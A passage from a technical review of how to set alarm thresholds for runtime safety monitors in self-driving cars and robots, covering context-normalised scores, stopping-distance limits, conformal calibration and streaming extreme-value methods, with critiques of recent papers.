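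The gain was smaller on 60 photographs from the web, which show animals, rocks and other dangers in more varied surroundings. The false alarm rate at 95% recall fell from 64.9% to 49.7%, which is still far too high for use in a car.

Later detectors did much better on some benchmarks. Jung and colleagues' method had a false alarm rate of 16.8% on 30 photographs with pasted-in objects. PEBAL, the detector that later failed in smog, had a rate of 1.5% on what appears to be the same set, after extra training on examples of strange objects. Class averages from clear images would not have prevented PEBAL's failure in smog, because smog changes the scores within each class.

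Another weakness of normalising by predicted class is that a truly unexpected object has no correct class, so the monitor always uses the statistics of a wrong one. A dog mistaken for road may stand out because real road usually has high logits, but the same dog may look normal if the network mistakes it for a class with low and variable logits.

### What counts as a normal gap

A neural network can estimate the mean and spread for any combination of circumstances, so driving doesn't have to be divided into categories. *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the spacing between road users. Its method, the Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM), builds on the theory in *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) and learns from recordings of everyday driving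 without crash labels.

The network receives the context *X*, which can include speeds, directions, weather and light. It returns the mean *μ*(*X*) and standard deviation *σ*(*X*) of the logarithm of normal spacing. The risk score for a current gap *s* is the share of normal gaps in the same context that are larger:

score = ½ [1 − erf((ln *s* − *μ*(*X*)) / (*σ*(*X*)√2))]

The error function erf converts the normalised gap into a probability. Suppose the median gap is 8 metres in slow city traffic and 40 metres on a motorway, with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale in both. A gap of 12 metres scores 0.16 in the city and 0.999 on the motorway. A single threshold of 0.99 would raise an alarm for gaps below 3.2 metres in the city and below 15.8 metres on the motorway. Jiao and colleagues add extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events, to estimate the probability of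 a conflict from an unusually small gap.

In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) retested GSSM on reconstructed crashes and near-crashes from two large studies of everyday driving, the 100-Car study and SHRP2. They compared it with two-dimensional time-to-collision, time advantage (the time between two road users passing the same point), and their own score. They trained their score only on 100-Car data, using pairs of moments in which one was more dangerous than the other.

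| Score | Precision at 90% recall, 100-Car | Precision at 90% recall, SHRP2 | Warning time, 100-Car | Warning time, SHRP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 65.4% | 0% | 3.3 s | 1.8 s |
| Time advantage | 98.1% | 75.6% | 2.9 s | 0.8 s |
| GSSM | 97.2% | 93.7% | 3.5 s | 2.6 s |
| Li and colleagues' score | 99.4% | 93.7% | 4.3 s | 6.0 s |

(Warning time is the longest average warning at any threshold with at least 90% precision. The 0% presumably means that no threshold detected 90% of the SHRP2 crashes.)

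GSSM lost much less precision than the two simple measures on the second dataset, which supports adjusting for context. But every result in the table uses a threshold chosen from the labels of the same dataset. The comparison therefore shows that the ranking of situations transfers, but not whether a threshold from the 100-Car data would keep its error rates on SHRP2.

The precision figures also come from data with a high proportion of dangerous sequences. The 100-Car set has 180 conflict sequences and 129 safe ones, so a monitor that flagged every sequence would have a precision of 58%.

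Li and colleagues' main objection to GSSM is that it judges danger by how unusual a gap is, though an unusual gap can be safe and a common one dangerous. If most drivers on a road follow too closely, GSSM learns to treat that as normal there.

### Calculating the threshold from stopping distance

Physics can supply a limit that doesn't depend on what other drivers do. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed *v* travels *v t* during its reaction time *t* and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking at deceleration *a*. Time-to-collision is distance divided by speed, so the car can just stop if braking is triggered at a time-to-collision of

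*t* + *v*/(2*a*)

The table uses a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, and compares this limit with a fixed threshold of 2 seconds.

| Speed | Time-to-collision needed | Distance needed | Distance at a 2 s alarm | Outcome with the 2 s alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.9 s | 4.6 m | 10 m | Stops with 5.4 m to spare |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.3 s | 13.3 m | 20 m | Stops with 6.7 m to spare |
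| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2.2 s | 43.3 m | 40 m | Hits the obstacle at 23 km/h |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 3.0 s | 90 m | 60 m | Hits the obstacle at 68 km/h |

The fixed threshold is correct only at 18 metres per second (65 km/h). With it, the monitor stops the car more than a second too early in a car park and a second too late on a motorway.

*Patronus*, a driving system for the CARLA simulator, has this fault. Pal (2026) reports that it brakes when the time-to-collision falls below 1.5 seconds, whatever the speed. With the braking values above, 1.5 seconds is enough at speeds up to 12 metres per second (43 km/h). The system's cruising speed of 8.3 metres per second is within that limit, but its speed cap of 13.9 is not, and at that speed the car would need 1.7 seconds.

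Pal lists the fixed limit as a known issue and includes a plan to replace it with limits that depend on speed. One planned formula sets the minimum time gap at *t* + *v*/*a*, the total time the car takes to stop. This is stricter than necessary for a stationary obstacle, where the stopping distance requires a gap of only *t* + *v*/(2*a*). At 30 metres per second, the planned formula gives 5.5 seconds instead of 3.0.

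On the wet road from the earlier stopping-distance example, the limit at 30 metres per second rises from 3.0 to 4.3 seconds. If the monitor still assumes dry tarmac, the car hits the obstacle at 62 km/h. The driving context therefore includes road grip, which the car can't measure directly until the tyres begin to slip.

The threshold also depends on how the obstacle is moving. If the vehicle ahead drives steadily at 25 metres per second and the car behind at 30, the car behind only has to slow by 5 metres per second, and a threshold of 0.9 seconds is enough. A threshold based on the car's own speed would raise the alarm at 3.0 seconds. But if both cars drive at 30 metres per second with a gap of 10 metres, the gap isn't closing, so the time-to-collision is infinite. If the car in front then brakes fully, the one behind travels 15 metres before it reacts, and they collide.

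Engineers can also account for the physics in the score and keep the threshold fixed. The deceleration needed to stop after the reaction time is *v*²/(2(*d* − *v t*)), where *v* is the speed, *t* is the reaction time and *d* is the distance to the obstacle. It equals 6 metres per second squared in every row of the table if the alarm comes at the distance needed, so one threshold on required deceleration works at all speeds.

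A car can avoid a collision by swerving as well as by braking. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) criticises time-to-collision for reducing a two-dimensional problem to one dimension, and proposes a score based on the acceleration needed to evade. Moving 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes 0.9 seconds at any speed, or 1.4 seconds with the reaction time. At 30 metres per second, the car can therefore still swerve long after it is too late to brake, provided there is free space beside it.

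### Lowering confidence as images become stranger

Some monitors predict the probability that the car will remain safe. A threshold on that probability has a clear meaning only if the probability is accurate, and networks tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an anomaly score to correct this overconfidence without retraining the predictor.

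1. An autoencoder rebuilds recent camera images, and the system averages the reconstruction error.
2. The system subtracts the normal mean and divides by two standard deviations. It limits the result *ρ* to values between 0 and 1.
3. It computes a temperature *T* = *T*₀ exp(*w*₁*ρ* + *w*₂*δ*), where *δ* is a similar score for unusual steering and motion. The team fitted *T*₀ and the weights beforehand.
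4. It converts the predicted probability of safety *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), divides by *T* and converts the result back. A temperature above 1 moves the probability towards 50%.

For example, a temperature of 2 lowers a 95% probability of safety to 81%. If the car must slow down whenever the corrected probability is below 90%, this temperature raises the equivalent threshold on the uncorrected probability to 98.8%. The correction therefore acts as a threshold that tightens as images become stranger.

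The effect depends on the threshold. No temperature can move a probability across 50%, the cut-off that Mao and colleagues use to label a prediction safe or unsafe, so their labels stay the same. With a cut-off of 10%, the correction would do the opposite of what is intended, because correcting for a strange image would raise a 5% probability of safety to 19% and cancel the alarm.

The team tested the method on a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving model car, on an indoor track about 20 metres long. They introduced darkness, blur, disturbed steering and throttle commands, and processing delays, none of which they had used to fit the correction. They measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

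| Method | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.274 |
| One fixed temperature | 0.218 |
| Best competing method | 0.184 |
| Averaging over the original image and eight altered copies | 0.162 |
| Averaging and the image score *ρ* | 0.116 |
| Averaging, *ρ* and the motion score *δ* | 0.116 |

The motion score did not change the average. Mao and colleagues explain that steering faults and delays soon push the car into unusual positions, where the camera images also look strange.

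The new method improved calibration error by 37% over the best competitor, but a predictor can have low calibration error without distinguishing safe frames from unsafe ones. Between 43% and 71% of frames were safe in the four tests. A predictor that gave every frame a 50% chance of being safe would therefore have had an average calibration error of about 0.11, slightly better than the new method, but would have been useless as a warning. In darkness, the AUROC of the underlying predictor fell from 0.944 to 0.676. Lower confidence is appropriate there, but the paper doesn't show that it helps separate safe frames from unsafe ones. The team left controlling the car with the corrected probabilities for later work.

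Another problem is that *ρ* is capped at 1, so every reconstruction error more than two standard deviations above normal gets the same value. Dim light and near-total darkness can then lead to the same correction, although the predictor may be much less reliable in the dark.

### A threshold that follows traffic density

Traffic itself can set the threshold. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, describes a shield, a component that checks each action of a learned driving policy and replaces it if the estimated risk is too high. The largest risk it allows at step *t* is

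*τ* = (remaining risk budget / remaining steps) × *g*

The factor *g* lies between 0 and 1. It falls when traffic is dense or when density differs sharply from its recent average, which Tomashevskiy treats as a sign of a new traffic regime. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the shield initially allows a risk of 0.1 per step. If dense traffic halves *g*, the limit falls to 0.05.

The budget also makes the shield most lenient just before the end of a quiet drive. If the car uses none of its budget in the first 90 steps, the limit rises to 10/10 = 1, ten times its original value, unless dense traffic lowers it. Tomashevskiy describes the shield as tightening during a drive, but this happens only if the car uses its budget faster than average.

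Tomashevskiy tested the shield in a driving simulator on merging, motorway, intersection and racetrack tasks, each with four levels of change in traffic. The average collision rate fell from 8.2% with the same policy and no shield to 0.7% with the shield. In the merging task with the most variable traffic, it fell only from 2.5% to 2.0%. These results don't show that adapting the threshold to density helped, because a shield with a fixed threshold might have prevented just as many collisions.

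The paper lists short training runs, few random seeds and simple measures of density among its limitations. It also assumes that a safe alternative action always exists. In the published results for merging, the standard deviations of collision rate, proximity risk and minimum distance are identical in every condition. These are different quantities, so at least some of the figures are probably wrong.

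### Wrong, rare and missing contexts

A monitor that misclassifies the context applies the wrong threshold. In the example of dry days and wet nights, using the dry-day threshold on a wet night causes false alarms in 91% of safe windows, and using the wet-night threshold on a dry day detects only 5% of hazards.

Context-dependent thresholds still help if the monitor occasionally misidentifies the context. If it confuses the two contexts 10% of the time, the average false alarm rate rises from 5% to 9% and recall falls from 91% to 87%. A single threshold with the same 9% false alarm rate would have a recall of only 58%. But this calculation assumes that mistakes occur at random. A dirty lens or blinding sun can cause errors in the context classifier and the driving network at the same time, making the monitor less reliable when it is most needed.

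Rare contexts provide little data, so thresholds set for them can produce more false alarms than intended. If engineers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the scores from only ten independent windows from snowy nights, a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms will give 2.7% on average, even if the scores follow a normal curve exactly. Under the same conditions, a threshold meant to give 0.01% will average about 0.3%, thirty times the target.

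Engineers can reduce this error by sharing data between contexts. If weather, light and road type each add a fixed amount to the mean score, ten numbers describe the means of all 60 contexts. This assumption fails when conditions interact, as when headlights reflect off a wet road at night. Engineers can also move the estimate for a rare context towards the overall average, but this works badly for tunnels and other contexts that differ from the average. Conformal methods can give a guarantee for each context, but they still need enough calibration data from each.

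Some driving contexts have no entry in the threshold table. If the table has no entry for sandstorms, for example, the monitor can use the lowest threshold in the table, which risks constant false alarms, or treat the situation as outside the operational design domain (ODD) and request a fallback. It shouldn't silently use the nearest entry, because there is no guarantee that the new context is similar to a known one.

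An entry also has no effect if the software never selects it. Pal's system defines adjustments for school zones, roadworks, bad weather, night driving and nearby emergency vehicles, which would lengthen the time-to-collision limit by up to 40%. An audit found that the code never activates them. All 36 recorded test drives took place at noon in clear weather, so they would not have revealed that the weather and night adjustments were inactive.

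### Fog as an excuse and as a danger

A deeper problem with using context is that two methods can respond to the same information in opposite ways. In dense traffic, GSSM can treat a small gap as less alarming because small gaps are normal there, while Tomashevskiy's shield becomes stricter because there is less room for error.

Fog creates the same conflict. It makes images harder to reconstruct even when the car is driving well, which is a reason to raise the threshold, but it also hides obstacles, which is a reason to lower it. In the earlier motorway example, raising the threshold to restore the old false alarm rate cancelled the extra sensitivity needed for more frequent hazards.

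A score based on normal behaviour can miss danger. Suppose visibility is 50 metres and most recorded drivers travel at 30 metres per second. Their speed and spacing are normal for that fog, so a normalised score stays low. But a car at that speed needs 90 metres to stop, so it would hit a stationary vehicle that appears out of the fog.

Engineers can normalise the camera score for fog's effect on the image and keep a separate limit on speed for reduced visibility. With the same reaction time and brakes, a driver who can see 50 metres ahead must go no faster than about 22 metres per second (78 km/h) to stop in time. That limit should apply no matter how many drivers in the calibration data exceeded it.

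## Conformal calibration and its guarantee

Conformal prediction sets each threshold using a refinement of the empirical quantile. It limits the false alarm rate as long as the drives are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the recorded drives together with the next one does not change their joint distribution.

### Ranking drives

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has five steps.

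1. Record *n* normal drives that play no part in training the monitor.
2. Give each drive a single score, the highest anomaly score at any moment of the drive.
3. Choose *a*, the largest acceptable share of normal drives with a false alarm.
4. Calculate *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *a*) and round it up to a whole number.
5. Sort the *n* scores and use the *k*-th smallest as the threshold. The monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds it.

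With 99 drives and *a* = 5%, *k* is 95, so four of the recorded drives score above the threshold. A new normal drive brings the total to 100. If all 100 are exchangeable, the new drive is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is 96 or higher, which has a probability of 5 in 100. Tied scores can only lower this probability.

With *a* = 1%, *k* is 99 and the threshold is the highest recorded score. A new drive exceeds it only if it scores higher than all 99 recorded drives, which has a probability of 1%. With *a* = 0.5%, *k* would be 100, but there is no hundredth score, so 99 drives are too few for a limit that strict. The rule needs at least 1/*a* − 1 drives. The table assumes that each drive lasts ten minutes.

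| Limit *a* | Fewest drives | Recording time | Average time between drives with a false alarm, at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 3.2 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 1% | 99 | 16.5 hours | 16.7 hours |
| 0.1% | 999 | 166.5 hours | 166.7 hours |

The last two columns are nearly equal. To guarantee no more than one false alarm in a given number of hours, engineers have to record about that many hours of normal driving.

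The "+ 1" in step 4 corrects for small samples. With 20 drives and a 5% limit, plain counting picks the 19th-lowest score, and a new drive has a 2/21 (9.5%) chance of exceeding it. The conformal rule picks the 20th, which lowers the chance to 4.8%.

The guarantee holds on average over all possible calibration sets, so the threshold from a particular set can produce a false alarm rate above the limit. With 99 independent drives and a 5% limit, about one calibration set in ten produces a threshold with a true false alarm rate above 8%. Engineers who want 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5% need to use the 98th score instead of the 95th.

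### Why each drive gets only one score

The calibration ranks drives instead of frames because a frame resembles others from its own drive more than frames from a new one, so frames are not exchangeable in the way the proof requires. The 99 drives contain 594,000 frames at ten frames a second, but this larger count does not justify the far stricter limit it might suggest. A limit of 5% per frame would also permit alarms in 300 frames of every ten-minute drive.

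Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, make the same argument for a robot. Moments within a run are correlated, but the maximum scores of different runs can still be exchangeable. They smooth the scores first so that a single odd reading doesn't determine the maximum.

Setting a separate limit for each moment doesn't control the false-alarm rate over a whole run. If a run has ten independent moments, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of normal runs will contain at least one. In simulation tests of *ReAP*, the failure monitor for robot arms, the visual detector had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of successful runs without an alarm) of 61.8% with separate limits and 74.4% with one limit for the whole run. However, the separate limits raised alarms earlier.

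When calibration uses whole drives, their length matters because a longer drive has more chances to reach a high score. If a threshold has a 5% false alarm rate on ten-minute drives, it would cause a false alarm in about 26% of hour-long drives, assuming the six ten-minute stretches are independent. The calibration drives therefore need the same mix of lengths as future drives.

Results can vary widely when runs are scarce, as Ward and colleagues found in an experiment with a two-armed robot. A technician controlled it remotely to plug in cables in a data centre. The team used seven normal runs for calibration, and seven normal and nine failed runs for testing. With seven calibration runs, the strictest false-alarm limit that the rule can guarantee is 1/8, or 12.5%, and the team chose 15%. Over 32 reshuffles of the normal runs, their best score left 87.9% of normal runs without an alarm,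 with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, and caught 95.1% of failures.

One of their baselines also casts doubt on the calibration. The guarantee depends only on how the scores rank, so it should hold for any score, even an uninformative one. Yet with random numbers as scores, only 55.3% of normal runs passed without an alarm, below the target of 85%. Ward and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the small number of runs, which can make the calibration half differ from the test half. But those differences should largely average out over 32 reshuffles, so some step of their calculation may also depart from the conformal rule.

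### Limiting misses instead of false alarms

Engineers can also use this ranking to limit misses by applying it to recordings of hazardous drives. For each drive, they take the highest score before the last moment at which a response would still have helped. They then set the threshold at one of the lowest of these scores. With 59 hazardous drives and a 5% limit on misses, the threshold is the third-lowest score, and the monitor raises an alarm at or above it. A new, exchangeable hazardous drive stays below the threshold only if it ranks among the lowest three of 60, which has a probability of 5%.

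This threshold may be too low for the false alarm limit. Suppose normal drives require a threshold of at least 0.060 and hazardous drives require one of at most 0.070. Any value in between satisfies both limits. If normal drives instead require at least 0.070 and hazardous drives at most 0.060, no threshold has both guarantees, and the engineers need a better score, more data or looser limits.

In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a miss limit for monitors that recognise events in camera images. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the monitor measures its distance from the embedding of a reference image. A small distance means the event, such as coming close to an obstacle, is probably happening. The threshold is the maximum distance at which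 the monitor reports the event, so a higher threshold catches more events.

For each calibration run, the team took the largest distance recorded while the event was happening, which corresponds to the moment hardest to recognise. They ranked these distances and chose the threshold so that, in at least 90% of new runs, the monitor would recognise every moment of the event. One test used 100 runs of a simple simulated car moving at constant speed on a flat map, with 40% of the data used for calibration. Another used a simulated robot arm. The table compares the conformal threshold with one tuned for the best F1 on labeled data.

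| Event | Recall, tuned | Recall, conformal | Precision, tuned | Precision, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaches its goal | 83% | 93% | 87% | 79% |
| Car comes near an obstacle | 94% | 92% | 69% | 70% |
| Arm grasps an object | 99.9% | 88.3% | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| Arm places an object | 100% | 91.6% | 90.1% | 92.6% |

Kapoor and colleagues present the conformal threshold as the safer choice, but it raised recall for only one of the four events. The method aims for the error rate that the user requests. If the tuned threshold already misses less than that, conformal calibration can make the monitor less sensitive. (The table counts frames, while the guarantee concerns whole runs, so these figures don't test the guarantee directly.)

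A limit on the miss rate also requires recorded failures, and a 5% limit requires at least 19. The limit doesn't cover a new kind of failure, because it is not exchangeable with the recorded ones.

### A guarantee for each context

Like any pooled threshold, a conformal one can meet its false-alarm limit on average but exceed it in particular conditions. Suppose 90 of the 99 calibration drives were on dry days and nine on wet nights, and every wet drive scored higher than every dry one. With a 5% limit, the threshold is the fifth-highest score, so four of the nine wet drives lie above it. A new wet drive has a 5/10, or 50%, chance of exceeding the threshold, while a new dry drive almost never does. Overall, about 5% of drives have a false alarm, consistent with the guarantee.

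Applying the rule separately to each context gives each one its own guarantee, but every context then needs enough drives. The nine wet drives can't support any limit below 10%. For a 1% limit in 60 contexts, engineers need at least 5,940 drives, or 990 hours if each drive lasts ten minutes. The monitor must also identify the context the same way during calibration and on the road.

*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) calibrates separately by outcome instead of by context. The team used camera videos from a robot that reads gauges in offices and on industrial sites. They trained one network to predict the next frame in videos of successful inspections and another in videos of failed ones, such as those where something blocked the gauge. They then calibrated one threshold on 45 successful videos and another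 on 37 failed ones, using the highest prediction error in each video. They trimmed the videos to equal length so that none would dominate. A video whose prediction error exceeds both thresholds counts as unfamiliar.

| Quantile for both thresholds | Unfamiliar videos recognised | Failures recognised | Successes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| 95% | 77% | 89% | 76% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 9% |

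Raising both thresholds made the system recognise fewer successes and fewer unfamiliar videos. A video counts as a success only if its error is below the success threshold and above the failure threshold, so a higher failure threshold excludes more genuine successes. A stricter limit on one kind of mistake can therefore increase another kind.

### Thresholds that change during a task

A robot arm's anomaly score often rises when the arm touches an object, even if nothing is wrong. A constant threshold high enough to avoid false alarms during the grasp may then miss failures while the arm moves through empty space. Functional conformal prediction lets the threshold change over time with the score's normal pattern.

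1. Divide the successful calibration runs into two groups.
2. Use the first group to calculate the mean score *μ*ₜ and a measure of spread *σ*ₜ for each moment *t*.
3. For each run in the second group, find the largest value of (*s*ₜ − *μ*ₜ)/*σ*ₜ over the whole run, where *s*ₜ is the score.
4. Rank these values and choose *h* with the conformal rule.
5. Set the threshold at each moment to *μ*ₜ + *hσ*ₜ.

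Each run in the second group still contributes only one number, so the ranking argument applies as before. Suppose *h* is 2. During the approach, the normal score averages 0.20 with a spread of 0.05, so the threshold is 0.30. During the grasp, the normal score averages 0.50 with a spread of 0.10, so the threshold rises to 0.70. A score of 0.40 would set off an alarm during the approach but not during the grasp.

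Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, compared this method with two constant thresholds, one set at 0.5, the middle of the score's range, and the other set by split conformal prediction. They used ten simulated household tasks and two robot control models, OpenVLA and π0. In each of three repetitions, they trained the failure monitor on seven tasks and held out the other three as unfamiliar tasks. The table gives balanced accuracy, which for the conformal methods is averaged over limits of 15%, 20% and 25%.

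| Control model and tasks | Fixed at 0.5 | Constant conformal | Time-varying conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, familiar | 85.9% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| OpenVLA, unfamiliar | 79.2% | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| π0, familiar | 82.7% | 72.9% | 88.5% |
| π0, unfamiliar | 70.7% | 70.3% | 89.2% |

Letting the threshold vary made almost no difference for OpenVLA but helped a great deal for π0. The constant conformal threshold did worse for π0 than the arbitrary value of 0.5. Results for π0 with these two constant thresholds varied by 8 to 10 percentage points between repetitions, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Balanced accuracy combines false alarms with misses, so the table doesn't show whether false alarms stayed within the chosen limits.

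The difference between these robots and cars matters most for time-varying thresholds. A robot that puts a mug in a microwave goes through the same phases each time, but a drive has no fixed phases. Five minutes in, the car may be at a junction one day and on a motorway the next. A shuttle bus on a fixed route is closer to the robot, since its threshold could vary with position on the route instead of time.

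*ReAP* measures progress as a share of the run's length. A monitor can't know how long the current run will last, so it uses the average length of successful runs instead. Calibration scores use each run's true length, so they are not strictly comparable with the monitor's scores. *ReAP* claims no exact guarantee, but it attributes this to taking plain quantiles without the correction for sample size, not to the mismatch in lengths.

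*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) chooses thresholds by image similarity instead of elapsed time. Its monitor finds the moment in stored demonstrations that looks most like the current camera image and uses the thresholds for that moment. Each patch of the image has its own threshold, because some parts of a scene normally vary more than others. A car could look up similar road scenes in the same way, but a few dozen drives would cover far less of what it will see in a city than a few dozen demonstrations cover of what a robot will see in a single task.

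For most drives, context is a more natural choice than time. Engineers can normalise scores by context, as described earlier, then rank the highest normalised score from each calibration drive to choose the multiplier *k*. This method does not assume that scores follow a normal curve. The false alarm limit holds on average over all drives, but not necessarily in each context.

### Several monitors, one limit

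If two monitors each have a false alarm limit of *a* and either can raise an alarm, their combined false alarm rate is guaranteed only to be at most 2*a*. *ReAP* combines a detector that assesses the current image with a predictor that assesses the next planned movements. In one simulated test with OpenVLA, each had a target false alarm rate of 15%. Of 75 successful runs, the detector alone would have flagged 14 and the predictor alone 13. Together they flagged 21, or 28%, close to the combined limit of 30%. With π0, the two together flagged only three of 90 successful runs.

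Engineers can restore the original limit by dividing it among the monitors. With fifteen monitors and an overall limit of 1%, each gets a limit of 0.067%, which requires at least 1,499 drives. Engineers can also put all fifteen scores on a common scale, record the highest score from any monitor in each drive, and rank these highest scores. This requires only 99 drives, plus separate data to set the scales.

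### Allowing for a limited shift

Robust versions of conformal prediction set a stricter limit in advance to allow for differences between the calibration drives and the new road. Engineers must first specify how large those differences can be.

One option is to assume a bound on how much more common any kind of drive can become. In the example with 90 dry drives and nine wet ones, suppose wet nights later make up half of all drives, roughly five times their original share. The false alarm rate can then rise to at most about five times the limit. Calibrating at 1% instead of 5% compensates for this. The threshold becomes the highest of the 99 scores, a new wet drive exceeds it with a probability of 1/10, and the overall false alarm rate is 5%. The method can't compensate for conditions that are missing from the calibration set, because their original share is zero and no finite factor can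 account for an increase from zero.

It also fails when the scores themselves shift. In the earlier example based on SelfOracle's Gamma curve, foliage raised all scores by 20%. Very high scores then become many times more common, and the factor has no upper limit. Engineers can instead limit the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two roads, and add that limit to the false alarm limit. If drive scores followed the same Gamma curve, this distance would be about 27 percentage points for the foliage. A 5% limit would become 32%, although the true false alarm rate would be 19%. No choice of *a* could bring the guaranteed limit below 27%, so this method is useful only for much smaller shifts.

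### The tuning that remains

Conformal calibration removes much of the manual work. Engineers can limit false alarms with only a set of normal drives and an error rate, without labeled failures or a search through possible thresholds. But someone still has to choose the error rate, and the robot studies show that this choice can itself require tuning. Ho and colleagues compared three quantiles on their test videos and recommended 90% because it gave the best balance. Park and colleagues averaged over three limits because "no single *α* is universally optimal" (*α* is their symbol for *a*). If drives lasted ten minutes, their strictest limit, 15%, would allow a false alarm about every 67 minutes.

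Developers and users must still choose other settings. *ReAP* has six ways to calculate its time-varying thresholds, and its developers use validation data to pick one for each monitor. In Rolland and colleagues' system, the user decides what share of image patches must exceed their thresholds before the monitor raises an alarm. These choices affect how many failures the monitor catches, which a guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover. For example, a monitor that gave each drive a random score would meet a 5% false alarm limit but detect only 5% of hazardous drives.

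The guarantee also no longer holds when road conditions differ from those in the calibration data, which is the same problem that makes fixed thresholds transfer poorly. In the earlier example, ranking the dry-day scores instead of fitting a curve to them would not have prevented the false alarms on wet nights.

Several of the robotics researchers acknowledge the limitation. Park and colleagues write that exchangeability holds only approximately on unfamiliar tasks. Ho and colleagues say they can't assume the guarantee is valid. Ward and colleagues write that it may not hold in use because of changes in the environment, operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors.

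A software update can have the same effect. A *ReAP* monitor trained and calibrated on OpenVLA had a balanced accuracy of 81.8% when used with π0, compared with 86.5% for one trained and calibrated on π0. A monitor moved from π0 to OpenVLA reached 67.6%, compared with 77.0% for one trained and calibrated on OpenVLA. These differences combine the effects of the old threshold and the old training data.

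Engineers can therefore reuse the conformal procedure in a new city, but the threshold it produced in the old one has no guarantee there. For a 1% limit, they have to record at least 99 normal drives in the new city, and repeat this after any change that affects the scores. Ward and colleagues recommend repeating the calibration or adapting it during long deployments.

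## Thresholds that update while the vehicle drives

Recording 99 new drives in every city is expensive. Adjusting the threshold during the drive would be cheaper, because it uses scores and outcomes that the car produces anyway. Some methods adjust the threshold from recent scores alone, without checking whether the alarms were right. Others compare each prediction with what then happened and correct the threshold after mistakes.

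### Following recent scores

The simplest score-following method is a sliding-window quantile. The monitor stores, say, the last 1,000 scores, which is 100 seconds of driving at ten frames a second. At each frame it drops the oldest score, adds the newest and sets the threshold at the value that 5% of the stored scores exceed. Each time the system starts, the threshold is unreliable until the window has filled.

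Suppose a car enters a dark, wet tunnel and normal scores jump from the dry-day level to the wet-night level of the earlier example. Several minutes later the car leaves the tunnel and the scores drop back.

| Time since the change | False alarms after entering | Recall after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 91% | 5% |
| 10 s | 49% | 6% |
| 50 s | 10% | 10% |
| 90 s | 6% | 49% |
| 100 s | 5% | 91% |

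Most of the false alarms stop within 50 seconds of the car entering the tunnel. For 50 seconds after the car leaves, however, the monitor misses at least nine out of ten hazards, and recall recovers fully only when the last tunnel score has left the window. The threshold rises quickly and falls slowly because a small share of high scores is enough to raise a high quantile and keep it raised. A shorter window speeds up both changes but estimates the quantile from fewer scores.

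A threshold with a very long memory has the opposite weakness, because it adapts slowly to new scores. The streaming algorithm in *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (2019) estimates the 95th percentile of all scores since the start of a stream of transactions. As data accumulate, new scores hardly change the estimate. For one group of datasets, its developers used the 85th percentile instead because they had reason to expect more anomalies. Someone must therefore still decide how many alarms an updating quantile should raise. At the 95th percentile, it flags about 5% of frames on every road, however safe or dangerous.

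### Extreme-value thresholds

With 1,000 stored scores, a threshold that only 0.1% of them exceed depends on a single score. To set thresholds for rarer scores, *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) fits a curve to the highest scores only. Under mild conditions, the amounts by which values exceed a high level follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the distribution of the values as a whole, so engineers don't have to assume that all scores follow a Gamma or normal curve. The algorithm, SPOT (Streaming Peaks-Over-Threshold), has five steps.

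1. Choose *q*, the accepted probability that a normal score exceeds the threshold.
2. Collect the first *n* scores, about 1,000, and set a provisional level *t* at their 98% quantile.
3. Take the *N*ₜ scores above *t* and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to their excesses over *t*. The fit gives a scale *σ* and a shape *γ*, which is larger for heavier tails.
4. Set the alarm threshold to *z* = *t* + (*σ*/*γ*) × [(*qn*/*N*ₜ)⁻ᵞ − 1].
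5. Raise an alarm for any new score above *z* and leave that score out of the calculation. Add every other score to the count *n*. If it lies between *t* and *z*, also add it to the excesses and repeat steps 3 and 4.

In SelfOracle's worked example, the 98% quantile of the Gamma curve is 0.061. If 20 of 1,000 scores exceed it, and the tail has a scale of 0.005 and a shape (*γ*) close to zero, the threshold for *q* = 0.1% is 0.076, which is also the curve's true 99.9% quantile. A heavier tail (*γ* = 0.2) would raise the threshold to 0.082.

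The start-up period of 1,000 frames takes 100 seconds at ten frames a second, but it yields only about 20 excesses. SPOT assumes that scores are independent, but in a car, a single shadow lasting two seconds could produce all 20.

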